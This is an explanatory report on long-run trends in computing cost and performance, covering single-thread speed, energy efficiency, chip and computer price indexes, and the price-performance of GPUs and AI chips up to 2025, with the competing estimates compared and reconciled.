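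A one-time fourfold gain would account for about six years of the difference between growth of 20 and 42 percent a year, in logarithmic terms, but the fast period lasted 17 years. The rest had to come from a series of further improvements. Simple instructions suited pipelining, in which a processor works on several instructions at once, each at a different stage, as on an assembly line. Later processors started several instructions in the same clock cycle, and growing numbers of transistors made room for caches. Intel kept its older instruction set, but its processors translated those instructions internally into simpler ones, which gave them most of the same benefits.

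The timing depended on chip technology. In the early 1980s, manufacturers could for the first time fit 25,000 to 50,000 transistors on a chip, enough for a complete 32-bit processor. Programmers had also largely stopped writing in machine-specific languages, so companies could more easily sell processors with a new instruction set.

Estimates of how much processor design contributed vary. Hennessy and Patterson calculate that by 2003 processors were 7.5 times faster than chip technology alone would have made them, a factor that accounts for 28 percent of the logarithmic growth since 1986. Borkar and Chien attribute almost a hundredfold of a thousandfold gain over two decades to faster transistors, which leaves about a third of the logarithmic growth for design. González cites studies that divide the credit about equally.

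Better processors are a plausible cause of the acceleration in price-performance that Nordhaus dated to 1985 but did not explain, though they probably do not account for all of it. The growth rate of single-thread speed rose by about 22 percentage points in 1986, while the yearly rate of decline in cost rose by about 33 points among comparable PCs and 53 points in Nordhaus's regression. Lower prices and the changing mix of machines could make up the difference.

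By the early 2000s, there was also less to gain from running more instructions at once. Hennessy and Patterson describe a modern core that can have 60 instructions in progress. About 15 of these are branches, where the program can continue in two ways and the processor has to guess which. To keep the chance of a wrong guess among the 15 below 10 percent, it must predict each branch correctly 99.3 percent of the time. On an Intel Core i7, wrong guesses wasted an average of 19 percent of the instructions in SPEC's integer tests. Growth in single-thread speed would therefore probably have slowed somewhat even if Dennard scaling had continued.

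### Why more cores do not restore single-thread speed

A program runs faster on several cores only if they can share its work. Amdahl's law, from 1967, gives the limit. If a fraction s of the work has to run in sequence and n cores share the rest equally, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds on one core, and 10 of those seconds must run in sequence. On four cores, the other 90 seconds shrink to 22.5, so the program takes 32.5 seconds and runs 3.1 times as fast. On 64 cores it takes 11.4 seconds, and no number of cores can bring it below 10.

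| Share of work in sequence | 4 cores | 16 cores | 64 cores | Unlimited cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9 | 13.9 | 39 | 100 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The law also explains why the gains from adding cores shrink. If the number of cores had doubled every two years from one in 2004, it would have reached 64 in 2016. The first doubling would have made the program in the example run 1.8 times as fast, but going from 32 to 64 cores would have made it only 12 percent faster. Over the same 12 years, growth of 52 percent a year in single-thread speed would have made every program about 150 times faster, without any work by programmers.

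Real programs speed up less than the formula predicts, because cores spend time communicating and waiting for each other. Idle cores may also use power. If 1 percent of the work must run in sequence, 64 cores are only 39 times as fast as one, so if all of them draw full power throughout, about 40 percent of the energy is wasted.

This limit hardly affects buyers with many separate tasks, because extra cores still lower their cost of computation. A web server, for example, can spread thousands of unrelated requests over its cores. GPUs use the same approach on a much larger scale, with thousands of simple arithmetic units.

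### Single-thread speed since 2015

The figure of 3.5 percent a year became widely known because it implies a doubling time of 20 years. But it covers only the first two or three years after 2015, and it excludes results from the 2017 suite because Hennessy and Patterson had too few of them.

More recent data point to faster growth. Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) fitted a separate trend to the integer results of each SPEC suite. Speeds grew 26 percent a year in the suites of the 1990s, 14 percent in the next two suites, and 10.5 percent in the 2017 suite, which includes results up to 2025. The average desktop computer became ten times faster in the decade after 1992, but the next tenfold gain took about 20 years.

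The 10.5 percent and 3.5 percent rates are not directly comparable, because Shape of Code follows average systems while Hennessy and Patterson follow the fastest. In the 1990s the average improved only half as quickly. Some of the recent gain also comes from extra cores. Over eight years, a computer becomes 2.2 times as fast at 10.5 percent a year and 1.3 times as fast at 3.5 percent. If the true single-thread rate were still 3.5 percent, extra cores and other differences between the series would have to account for the remaining factor of 1.7. Single-thread growth has therefore probably recovered somewhat, perhaps to nearly 10 percent a year, but there is no sign in these data of a return to the rates before 2003.

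Higher clock speeds explain little of the recent gains. Shape of Code's *cpu frequency not relevant to spec benchmark performance* (2025) suggests that the gains come from faster memory access, larger caches and better branch prediction.

TechSpot reported that the average processor score on PassMark, a popular test for PCs, dropped in the first two months of 2025, for the first time in two decades. This is much weaker evidence, because the average depends on which users submit results and can fall even if every new processor is faster than the one it replaces.

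### Computations per unit of energy

Dennard's rule affects energy even more than speed. Under the rule, the energy per switch falls by a factor of k³, or about 2.7, each generation, but with a fixed voltage it falls only 1.4-fold. A speaker quoted by insideHPC gave similar figures for the gain in performance per watt: 2.8-fold per generation while voltages were falling and about 1.3-fold afterwards. With a new generation every two years, the doubling time for performance per watt would rise from about 1.4 years to more than five.

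Koomey, in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, reports that computations per unit of energy doubled every 1.6 years from the beginning of the computer age, but only every 2.6 years after 2000. AMD's data for its own processors from 2008 to 2016 match the slower trend almost exactly. The earlier pace also varied. According to Koomey, in *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis*, efficiency grew faster than average in the era of vacuum tubes, more slowly in that of discrete transistors, and doubled every 1.5 years from 1975.

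*Evolution of computing energy efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) found that the maximum energy efficiency of high-performance computers doubled every 2.3 years from 2008 to 2023. The sample was 9,682 machines from the TOP500 lists of the world's fastest computers, according to the University of Granada's *energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles every 27 months*.

In logarithmic terms, energy efficiency grew by about 43 percent a year over the long run and has grown by 27 to 30 percent a year since 2000. Its growth has therefore slowed much less than that of single-thread speed. If the insideHPC figure is right, smaller transistors account for only about half of the recent growth, and the rest has to come from design. Running more cores at lower speeds and moving work to specialized chips such as GPUs both improve efficiency, but they do little to speed up a program whose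 steps run one after another.

All these figures are for computers working at full load, but most PCs are idle or asleep much of the time. Koomey found that their efficiency in typical use improved faster than their peak efficiency between 2008 and 2016, because manufacturers reduced the power that idle machines draw.

Energy use increasingly affects the cost of large systems. Prieto and colleagues found that supercomputer performance doubled every 1.85 years, faster than energy efficiency did, which implies that power use grew by about 7 percent a year. In Hennessy and Patterson's 2012 example of a large data centre, the building cost $90 million, and 80 percent of that was for power and cooling. The power and cooling share alone was about as much as the $70 million for the computers and network equipment, although the operator has to replace that equipment every few years.

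## Price indexes for chips and computers since the 1990s

Single-thread speed grew more slowly after 2003, but the cost of computing did not necessarily fall more slowly too, because lower prices can make up for slower growth in speed. Economists have studied this with price indexes, which track the price of a product of constant quality. Their estimates of how fast microprocessor prices fell between 2009 and 2013 range from 6 to 42 percent a year, mainly because the indexes adjust for quality in different ways.

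### Hedonic and performance-based indexes

Suppose that a chip costs $300, and that a year later its maker adds one that is 50 percent faster, also for $300. Statisticians have three common ways to record the change:

- A matched-model index follows each model that is on sale in both years. If the old chip still costs $300, the index stays the same.
- A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how much buyers pay for each characteristic, such as clock speed or memory, and removes the part of any price change that these characteristics explain. If the new chip is faster for a reason that the regression leaves out, this index also misses the improvement.
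- A performance-based index divides the price by the measured speed on some task. It falls by a third.

All three would agree if the maker cut the old chip's price to $200, as it would have to in a competitive market to keep selling it.

Nordhaus compared his performance-based series with official and academic indexes. The table gives logarithmic rates after inflation.

| Index | Period | Yearly fall in price |
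|---|---|---|
| Official: computers and peripherals | 1990–2004 | 18% |
| Official: personal computers | 1990–2004 | 29% |
| Official: workstations and PCs, producer prices | 1993–2004 | 31% |
| Official: semiconductors, producer prices | 1990–2004 | 51% |
| Berndt and Rappaport: PCs | 1989–1999 | 38% |
| Chwelos: desktop computers | 1990–1998 | 37% |
| Nordhaus: computer power | 1969–2005 | 51% |
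| Nordhaus: computer power | 1990–2002 | 58% |

Over 12 years, computing would become about 1,000 times cheaper at Nordhaus's rate for 1990–2002, but about eight times cheaper at the official rate for computers and peripherals. He offers two reasons for the gap. The first is that official indexes relied on a computer's components rather than its performance. An earlier regression for desktop computers by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) included clock speed, memory, disk size and whether the machine came with speakers or a fax modem, but no test of performance. The second reason, which he considers more important, is that computers increasingly do things besides computing, and the parts for those things fell in price more slowly.

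The table supports his ranking. Chwelos's index accounted for performance, yet it fell no faster than Berndt and Rappaport's, which used an ordinary hedonic method. The parts of a computer whose prices fell more slowly could easily produce a gap of this size. If computation made up half the value of a computer and became 50 percent cheaper a year, while the other half became 10 percent cheaper, a well-made hedonic index would fall 30 percent a year. That figure would be correct for computers as products but would understate progress in price-performance.

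### The acceleration of chip prices in the mid-1990s

Indexes for chips avoid most of this problem because they leave out disks, ports and software. They show an acceleration about ten years after the one in Nordhaus's series. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, found that the average price of chips fell 22.5 percent a year from 1975 to 1994, 47 percent a year from 1994 to 2001, and 28 percent a year from 2001 to 2004. The prices of microprocessors, which made up nearly half of US chip shipments by value, fell 30 percent a year from 1988 to 1994 and 63 percent a year from 1994 to 2001. These are ordinary yearly percentage declines, as are the other declines in chip prices up to 2013 unless marked otherwise.

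They also tested whether the changes were more than random variation, using a method that allows up to two breaks and doesn't fix their dates in advance. Microprocessor prices had clear breaks in 1994 and 2001. The evidence was weaker for memory chips, which had breaks in late 1995 and late 2001. It was weakest for chips as a whole, which had a single break in 1995 that was significant only at the 10 percent level.

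In 2001, the economist Dale Jorgenson proposed that a shorter technology cycle explained the faster price declines, according to Aizcorbe and colleagues. A technology cycle is the time manufacturers need to make the smallest feature on a chip 30 percent narrower, which halves the area of a component. The industry had moved from a three-year cycle to a two-year one. Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, calculated that if the cost of processing a given area of silicon stays constant, the cost of a transistor falls 21 percent a year with a three-year cycle and almost 30 percent with a two-year one. The shorter cycle therefore accounts for about 9 of the 33 percentage points by which the decline in microprocessor prices had sped up.

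To find the source of the rest, Aizcorbe and colleagues split the price of a transistor into two parts:

price per transistor = (price / cost) × (cost per transistor)

The markup is the ratio of price to cost, calculated from the accounts of Intel for microprocessors and of Micron, the largest US producer, for memory chips. The remainder covers whatever the price per transistor could not explain, which includes improvements in quality other than the number of transistors, plus measurement error. In the table, a minus sign means the factor lowered prices.

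| Contribution to yearly price change (points) | Microprocessors 1988–94 | 1994–2001 | 2001–04 | Memory chips 1990–95 | 1995–2001 | 2001–04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markup | +3 | −5 | +11 | +15 | −15 | +11 |
| Cost per transistor | −32 | −35 | −26 | −25 | −45 | −25 |
| Interaction of the two | −1 | +2 | −3 | −4 | +7 | −3 |
| Other quality and error | 0 | −25 | −23 | −1 | −1 | +6 |
| Total price change | −30 | −63 | −41 | −15 | −54 | −11 |

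Jorgenson's explanation is partly right for memory chips. Micron's costs fell much faster after 1995, but the swing in its markup was even larger, because a glut of new factories had pushed prices down. His explanation fits microprocessors less well. Intel's cost per transistor fell only 3 percentage points faster after 1994, and lower markups contributed 8 points. Together, these changes leave three-quarters of the acceleration unexplained.

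Aizcorbe and colleagues attribute much of that remainder to better processor designs, with more cache memory and faster connections to other parts of the computer. They also suggest that buyers became willing to pay more for speed as the internet and graphics-heavy programs spread. If so, part of the measured fall in prices reflects a change in demand rather than additional engineering progress.

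The timing is also uncertain. The chip industry's shared technology plan, the source of Jorgenson's dates, originally placed the start of the shorter cycle in the mid-1990s, but its 2005 edition moved it to 1998, about three years after the break in prices. Introduction dates for new manufacturing equipment suggest the change came in 1993, with an average cycle of 3.0 years before then and 1.9 years afterwards.

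The price slowdown of 2001 has even less to do with technology. The two-year cycle continued, and by Intel's own figures, production cost per transistor for its most advanced chips fell a steady 35 percent a year from 1995 to 2005. Prices fell more slowly largely because markups recovered after the technology crash of 2000–01, but the size of this effect depends on the dates chosen. If the period of rapid price declines ends in 2000 instead of 2001, the change in markups shrinks from 16.5 points to 5, and slower cost reduction becomes the main factor. The cost measure in this comparison covers all of Intel's spending and all its chips, so it can change with sales volume or the mix of products even if the technology advances steadily.

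### Intel's list prices and the dispute over the years after 2004

The official US price index for microprocessors shows a much deeper slowdown later in the decade. It fell 48 percent a year from 2000 to 2004, 26 percent from 2004 to 2009 and 6 percent from 2009 to 2013. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) argued that most of this slowdown came from a change in how Intel set its list prices.

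In 2000 and 2001, Intel cut the list price of every desktop processor within a year of its release. The share of models with a price cut in their first year fell to about 60 percent for those released from 2004 to 2009, and to about 20 percent for those released from 2010 to 2012. The official index appears to use a matched-model method, which tracks the prices of the same models over time, since Byrne and colleagues closely reproduced it by applying that method to Intel's list prices. Such an index changes little when old models keep their prices, even if new models are much better.

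Intel may have given large customers growing, unlisted discounts on older chips, or it may have charged the list price and sold few older chips. Either would distort the index, but Byrne and colleagues could not tell which happened because Intel does not publish what its customers pay. They also checked whether new chips had become more expensive, as they would have if quality-adjusted prices had stopped falling while chips kept getting faster. The average list price of new chips instead fell 11 percent a year between 2000 and 2013.

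They built a hedonic index to avoid the problem. It used 177 desktop processors with scores on SPEC's test programs, and it included only prices from each model's first year on sale. For each pair of neighbouring years, they fitted the equation

ln(price) = a + b × ln(SPEC score) + d × (1 if the price is from the later year) + error

where d is the logarithmic change in the price of a chip with a given score. For comparison, they also fitted versions with prices from a model's whole life, and versions that replaced the SPEC score with characteristics such as clock speed, cores and cache.

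| Index of microprocessor prices | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC score, first-year prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| SPEC score, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Characteristics, first-year prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |
| Characteristics, all prices | −41% | −25% | −12% |
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |

All the methods produce similar results for the years when Intel was still cutting prices on its existing chips, which supports the diagnosis. After 2004, the choice of quality measure matters most. Clock speeds had stopped rising, so an index based on chip characteristics shows little improvement, even though SPEC benchmark scores kept growing 29 percent a year.

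Flamm nevertheless concludes that the slowdown was real, based partly on evidence from products other than Intel's processors. In five Korean and Japanese indexes, memory prices fell between 27 and 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011. Over the next five years, annual changes in the same indexes ranged from a 14 percent fall to a 2 percent rise. The quality-adjusted price that contract manufacturers charged for finished wafers fell 16 percent in 2005 but only 8 percent in 2010.

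Intel's costs support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In figures Intel gave investors in 2015, cost per transistor fell 14 to 18 percent a year between 2002 and 2012, depending on the generation, and 22 percent a year between 2012 and 2014. These declines are much slower than the 35 percent in Intel's earlier figures, even for 2002 to 2005, which both sets cover. Flamm suspects that Intel estimated the later figures from a trend, because they show transistors shrinking by exactly the same percentage in five generations in a row.

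For Intel's processors, Flamm built his own hedonic index from many characteristics, including memory bandwidth, power use, built-in graphics and the chip's architecture. He argues that a regression should include these even if it has a perfect measure of performance, because they affect what a chip costs to make. In his view, the index based on SPEC scores falls so fast because it omits them. A single score also can't suit every buyer, because different programs benefit from different characteristics.

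He also compared Intel's list prices with prices at an online retailer and found no change in the relationship after 2006, which he took as evidence against hidden discounts. Byrne and colleagues replied that small buyers may always have paid the list price while large computer makers did not. According to one report they cite, Intel paid Dell $4.3 billion in rebates between 2003 and 2007.

Flamm's method includes a separate variable for each architecture, so it attributes any gain that arrives with a new design to the architecture instead of to the price trend. The trend then depends on chips that share an architecture across neighbouring periods, and after 2004 many of those chips kept their list prices. This flaw is similar to the one that Byrne and colleagues found in the official index. The memory and wafer prices are better evidence of a slowdown, but they do not measure the cost of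 computation.

The 42 percent rate for 2009–2013 is also less reliable because nearly half of the total decline came between 2010 and 2011, when the regression shows a fall of about 64 percent. The other three years average about 32 percent.

Performance per dollar can grow more slowly even while the price of a given level of performance falls steadily. In the regressions for 2000 to 2003, a chip with twice the SPEC score cost about twice as much. In those for 2009 to 2013, it cost six or seven times as much. When faster chips cost so much more, a large price cut buys only a small increase in speed. Dividing each year's price decline (d) by that year's premium (b) gives a rough estimate of how fast performance grew for a buyer with a fixed budget. In logarithmic terms, it grew 41 percent a year in 2000–04, 25 percent in 2004–09 and 21 percent in 2009–13.

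These estimates are rough because SPEC scores explain only about half of the variation in chip prices. If list prices of new chips fell at a steady 11 percent a year, growth in the ratio of average performance to average list price slowed less, from about 46 to 37 percent a year. That ratio also rises when the mix shifts towards cheaper models, which offer more performance per dollar. On either calculation, price-performance improved more slowly after 2004, but the slowdown was far smaller than the official index implies.

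Official figures show the yearly fall in PC prices slowing from a peak of 40 percent in the late 1990s to mostly 10 to 20 percent. Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope* quotes Sichel and his co-authors as asking why computer prices did not also keep falling quickly if processor prices did. They suspected that the computer index was faulty too, so it does not settle the question.

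A later approach counts transistors instead of using list prices or benchmarks. According to Coyle and Hampton, a 2023 study by Byrne, Hamins-Puertolas and Harnish measured chip output by the number of transistors on different types of chips and derived prices from that. It found that both the boom of the 1990s and the slowdown from the late 2000s were milder than in official data. Aizcorbe and colleagues' figures would also suggest a milder boom, because Intel's price per transistor fell only 8 points a year faster after 1994, compared with 33 points for the quality-adjusted price. But a transistor count ignores better designs, so it probably understates progress in the 1990s.

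### The cost of processor performance from 2000 to 2022

Coyle and Hampton measured performance per dollar directly and extended the record to 2022. They matched scores from three generations of SPEC's tests to the processors' release prices, which they collected from hardware websites and archived web pages. They converted scores between generations using machines that had run both tests, such as a Cisco server that scored 83 on the 2006 single-task test and 9.86 on the 2017 version.

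They then fitted a spline to the cost of performance in constant dollars, with knots at 2005, just after Dennard scaling ended, and at 2015. The table converts their published rates from base-10 logarithms to the natural logarithms used elsewhere. Throughput tests run many copies of a program at once, while single-task tests run one.

| Yearly fall in cost (logarithmic) | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
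|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number programs, throughput | 59% | 25% | 12% |
| Whole-number programs, single task | 25% | 14% | 6% |
| Floating-point programs, throughput | 60% | 24% | 10% |
| Floating-point programs, single task | 36% | 19% | rose 14% |
| Average of the four | 45% | 21% | 3% |
| Average without the last test | 48% | 21% | 9% |

In tests using whole-number programs, throughput became about 530 times cheaper over the whole period, while single-task speed became only about 22 times cheaper. But growth in throughput per dollar also slowed sharply after 2005, so the slowdown was not limited to programs that run in a single sequence.

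The average fall of 3 percent a year after 2015 is misleading because one of the four tests, single-task floating-point speed, lowers it. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing, along with the chip shortages after 2020, may have raised the cost of this speed. But floating-point throughput became cheaper over the same years. The two probably differ because a processor's price covers all its cores, while extra cores do little to improve a single-task score. Without the single-task test, the average fall is 9 percent a year, still less than half the rate of the previous decade.

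The sample is mostly servers, so the results may not hold for home computers. For machines with several processors, Coyle and Hampton multiplied the price of one by the number of processors, which probably overstates the cost. If such machines became more common in the sample, the true decline was somewhat faster than the measured one.

Their comparison with official statistics also needs care, because the official index they used, which fell only 6 percent a year in 2000–05, covers a broad group of semiconductor devices. The official index for microprocessors fell 65 percent a year in 2000–04, in logarithmic terms, which is faster than their estimate. The claim that official figures understate progress is therefore well supported for microprocessors only after 2004.

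### Dating the slowdown

The working paper dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s "but not earlier". The journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), moves the date to 2010. In the table, the average rate of decline more than halves at the 2005 knot, so neither date follows directly from it. The working paper's date fits a different series, throughput regardless of price, which grew at roughly its earlier pace until about 2015.

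The choice of knots, the years in which the fitted rate of decline can change, probably explains much of the disagreement. If the yearly decline had dropped once, from 45 to 3 percent in 2010, a fit with knots only at 2005 and 2015 would show a decline of roughly 24 percent a year between them, close to the 21 percent that Coyle and Hampton found. *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle* (Hampton, 2023) describes a slight slowdown around 2010 in the same data. The journal's date is therefore the better single estimate, but two smaller slowdowns, around 2005 and 2015, would fit about as well.

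Productivity growth slowed in many rich countries in the mid-2000s. Coyle and Hampton conclude that computing cannot be the cause because its slowdown came later. Their conclusion would not be supported if computing had slowed in 2005 rather than 2010.

### GPUs and cloud services

Using price and speed data for 470 GPUs from Epoch AI, Coyle and Hampton estimated that the cost of GPU computation fell 33 percent a year from 2006 to 2015 and 19 percent a year from 2015 to 2022, again in logarithmic terms. The decline slowed, as it did for ordinary processors, but after 2015 GPU costs still fell about six times as fast as the average for ordinary processors, or twice as fast if that average excludes the odd floating-point test.

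No direct data existed on how much computing people do on each kind of chip, so the estimates that combine the two kinds use three alternative assumptions. Two of them assume that GPUs had 1 percent of the total in 2006, and that their share then grew by 10 percent a year in one case and 30 percent a year in the other. The third uses the share of GPUs in the TOP500 list of supercomputers.

| Assumption | Final GPU share | Yearly fall in cost, 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
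|---|---|---|---|
| Processors only | 0% | 21% | 3% |
| Share grows 10% a year | 5% | 21% | 4% |
| TOP500 share | 45% | 23% | 14% |
| Share grows 30% a year | 50% | 21% | 19% |
| GPUs only | 100% | 33% | 19% |

The assumed growth in the GPU share hardly affects the result for 2005–15, when the share was still small, but it determines the result for 2015–22. If the share grew quickly, the slowdown of 2015 almost disappears, and if it grew slowly, the slowdown is nearly as deep as for processors alone. Hampton puts the total gain since 2000 at about 100-fold on the cautious assumption of slow growth and close to 300-fold on the generous assumption of fast growth.

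When the GPU share grows 30 percent a year, the combined cost of GPUs and processors falls slightly faster than the cost of GPUs alone (19.1 percent compared with 18.6), even though processors improved much more slowly. GPU costs had already fallen further than processor costs by 2015, so each increase in the GPU share lowers the average even if neither chip gets cheaper. Someone who moves work from processors to GPUs does get this saving, but it ends when the move is complete and isn't available for programs that GPUs run badly.

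Many businesses rent computing by the hour from cloud services. Coyle and Hampton tracked the UK prices of two popular sizes of Amazon server from 2010 to 2022 and adjusted them for hardware performance. According to Hampton, prices fell by more than 90 percent in a decade, an average logarithmic rate of at least 23 percent a year. The steepest fall came around late 2013, as new competitors entered the UK market, and the decline has been slower since the mid-2010s. Some of the earlier, faster decline may therefore reflect shrinking profit margins, as with chips in the 1990s.

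## Performance per dollar of GPUs and AI chips

After 2005, extra transistors did little to speed up programs that run as a single sequence of instructions, but GPUs could use them. Analysts agree that GPU computing became cheaper, but their estimates range from a doubling of price-performance every five years to a doubling every year and a half. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in which chips, prices and arithmetic operations they counted.

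### How GPUs avoided part of the slowdown

A core in an ordinary processor uses many of its transistors to run one sequence of instructions quickly, for example by predicting branches. A GPU instead has thousands of simple arithmetic units, and groups of them carry out the same instruction on different numbers at once. Adding transistors therefore raises throughput, even at the same clock speed. AI suits this design because most of its work is multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), and a chip can calculate each entry of the result independently.

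Nvidia then made its chips much better at this kind of work. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. An ordinary arithmetic unit in these chips does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, units that work on whole matrices. In a single cycle, the first version could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions.

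Lower precision further increased performance per dollar. Computers traditionally store a number with a decimal point in 32 or 64 bits, but neural networks usually work well with 16 or fewer. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so halving the number of bits usually doubles the operations per second. Nvidia added 16-bit arithmetic to its GPUs in 2016 and 4-bit arithmetic with the Blackwell generation of 2024.

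Tensor Cores and 16-bit arithmetic together made Nvidia's best GPUs roughly ten times faster at 16-bit work within a few years. Spread over the 18 years of data, that gain equals about 13 percentage points of logarithmic growth a year. The 16-bit speed of all the GPUs in the study grew 48 percent a year, so more than a quarter of that growth may have come from a jump that Nvidia cannot repeat. Del Sozzo and colleagues also think it implausible that number formats can keep getting shorter.

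Customers who need 64-bit numbers, mainly scientists, gained much less, because every type of arithmetic unit competes for the same space on the chip. The 64-bit speed of Nvidia's top GPUs peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since.

### Why the estimates from 2017 to 2022 disagree

In late 2017, AI Impacts found that the price of the cheapest 32-bit computation on GPUs was falling tenfold only every 10 to 16 years. This range came from launch prices and theoretical speeds listed on Wikipedia. A separate check using PassMark test scores and prices found a tenfold fall in 12 years. Neither source showed any slowing between 2011 and 2017.

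The same organization estimated that computing had become ten times cheaper every four years over the previous quarter-century. Grace (2017), who announced the result, thought a real slowdown was the most likely explanation. But she also noted that GPUs often looked much cheaper than the old trend would have predicted, which would be odd if progress had slowed. The older data came from different machines, measured in different ways, so the comparison is weak evidence that anything changed around 2010.

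The follow-up, AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), found that the rate of price decline depended on the type of operation. It used 38,138 online shop prices for 352 GPUs. The best available price per FLOPS fell tenfold in about 17 years for 32-bit operations, in 10 years for 16-bit operations, and in 5 years for 16-bit "fused multiply-adds", the operations that Tensor Cores perform.

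In 2022, Epoch AI combined two older datasets into a sample of 470 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. It doubled every 2.95 years among the 57 GPUs that offered the best value in the month they appeared, and every 2.07 years among 26 that researchers had used for machine learning.

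The table compares these results with those of Del Sozzo and colleagues. The rates are logarithmic.

| Study | GPUs | Prices | Operations | Doubling time | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | best value | mostly launch | 32-bit | 3–5 years | 14–23% |
| AI Impacts, 2019 | best value | shop | 32-bit | 5.1 years | 14% |
| AI Impacts, 2019 | best value | shop | 16-bit | 3.0 years | 23% |
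| AI Impacts, 2019 | best value | shop | 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 years | 46% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | all 470 | one per model | 32-bit | 2.5 years | 28% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | best value | one per model | 32-bit | 2.95 years | 23% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | used in machine learning | one per model | 32-bit | 2.1 years | 33% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia, data centre | launch | 32-bit | 2.5 years | 27% |
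| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia, data centre | launch | 16-bit | 2.0 years | 34% |

For 32-bit operations, the choice of GPUs accounts for about 5 points of the gap between Epoch AI's 28 percent and AI Impacts' 14 percent in 2019, and the choice of prices accounts for 3 or 4. AI Impacts followed only the best-value GPUs on sale, and Epoch AI's own rate for such GPUs is 23 percent. AI Impacts found 18 percent using launch prices. Starting its data in 2011 instead of 2007 lowers this to 17 percent, and switching to shop prices lowers it to 14.

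The different periods covered probably explain some of the remaining 5 points. The AI Impacts data ended in January 2020, nearly two years before Epoch AI's. At that point, the best performance per dollar at launch prices had not improved since 2017. There had been a similar pause from early 2009 to 2011. Coyle and Hampton also found slower growth after 2015 than before it in Epoch AI's sample of 470 GPUs.

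The fastest rate, 46 percent, covers only about five years, and Tensor Cores arrived midway through that period. Some GPUs with Tensor Cores offered roughly three times the performance per dollar of earlier ones, so about half of the tenfold gain, on a logarithmic scale, came in a single step. Epoch AI also objected that a similar estimate by AI Impacts depended on only nine data points.

The rate for GPUs used in machine learning could overstate how fast GPUs in general improved, because laboratories with growing budgets may have moved from ordinary GPUs to better ones. Epoch AI therefore preferred the 2.46-year figure for GPUs in general. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

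For AI, the most relevant estimate in the table is the two-year doubling time that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit operations. It covers the chips that AI companies mostly buy and the arithmetic they mostly use, and it includes Tensor Cores from the date they appeared. The studies that use only 32-bit numbers, including the Our World in Data series, miss much of what made these chips useful for AI.

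### AI chip sales from 2023 to 2025

All of these studies count a rarely bought GPU as heavily as a bestseller. Epoch AI's 2026 study instead estimates what the average dollar bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, and calculates

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

Performance here is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. Performance per dollar rose from about 560 billion bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. A line fitted to the logarithms of the 12 quarterly values gives growth of 49 percent a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 percent confidence interval is 36 to 66 percent a year, or a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

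The quarterly averages below are calculated from Epoch AI's data on each chip. An H100 at its 2025 price scores 1. The GB200 and GB300 are Nvidia's main Blackwell products.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | GB200 and GB300 share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Mid-2023 (third quarter) | 0.87 | 0% |
| Second quarter 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Third quarter 2024 | 1.03 | 0% |
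| Fourth quarter 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| First quarter 2025 | 1.60 | 47% |
| Second quarter 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Third quarter 2025 | 2.27 | 72% |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

In these data, price-performance was growing by 6 percent a year in mid-2024, a rate at which it takes 12 years to double, but it then doubled within a year. A test for a break in mid-2024 would probably find one, but the change came almost entirely from customers buying different chips. The GB200's score rose only from 1.72 to 1.76 in the year after its launch. That rise was due to inflation, because Epoch AI assumes a constant price for every chip except the H100 and its close relative, the H200.

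Growth also slowed once the switch to Blackwell was well advanced. In the last quarter of 2025 the average rose only 2.5 percent, or about 10 percent at an annual rate. A product cycle would produce this pattern, but a single quarter is weak evidence of one.

A three-year window can mislead because the growth it shows depends on where it falls in the product cycle. Suppose that a new generation arrives every two years with 2.2 times the performance per dollar, for long-run growth of 49 percent a year. Customers take a year to switch to it, and then nothing changes for a year. A three-year window that starts at the beginning of a switch includes two switches and shows growth of 70 percent a year. A window that starts just after a switch includes only one and shows growth of 30 percent a year. Epoch AI's confidence interval is narrower than this range because it reflects the scatter of 12 quarters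 but not where they fall in the cycle.

Even the choice of method changes the estimate over so short a period. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of 40 percent a year instead of 49.

A longer comparison helps show which rate is typical. In constant dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times as much per dollar. Over the nine years between the two chips, performance per dollar also grew by 49 percent a year.

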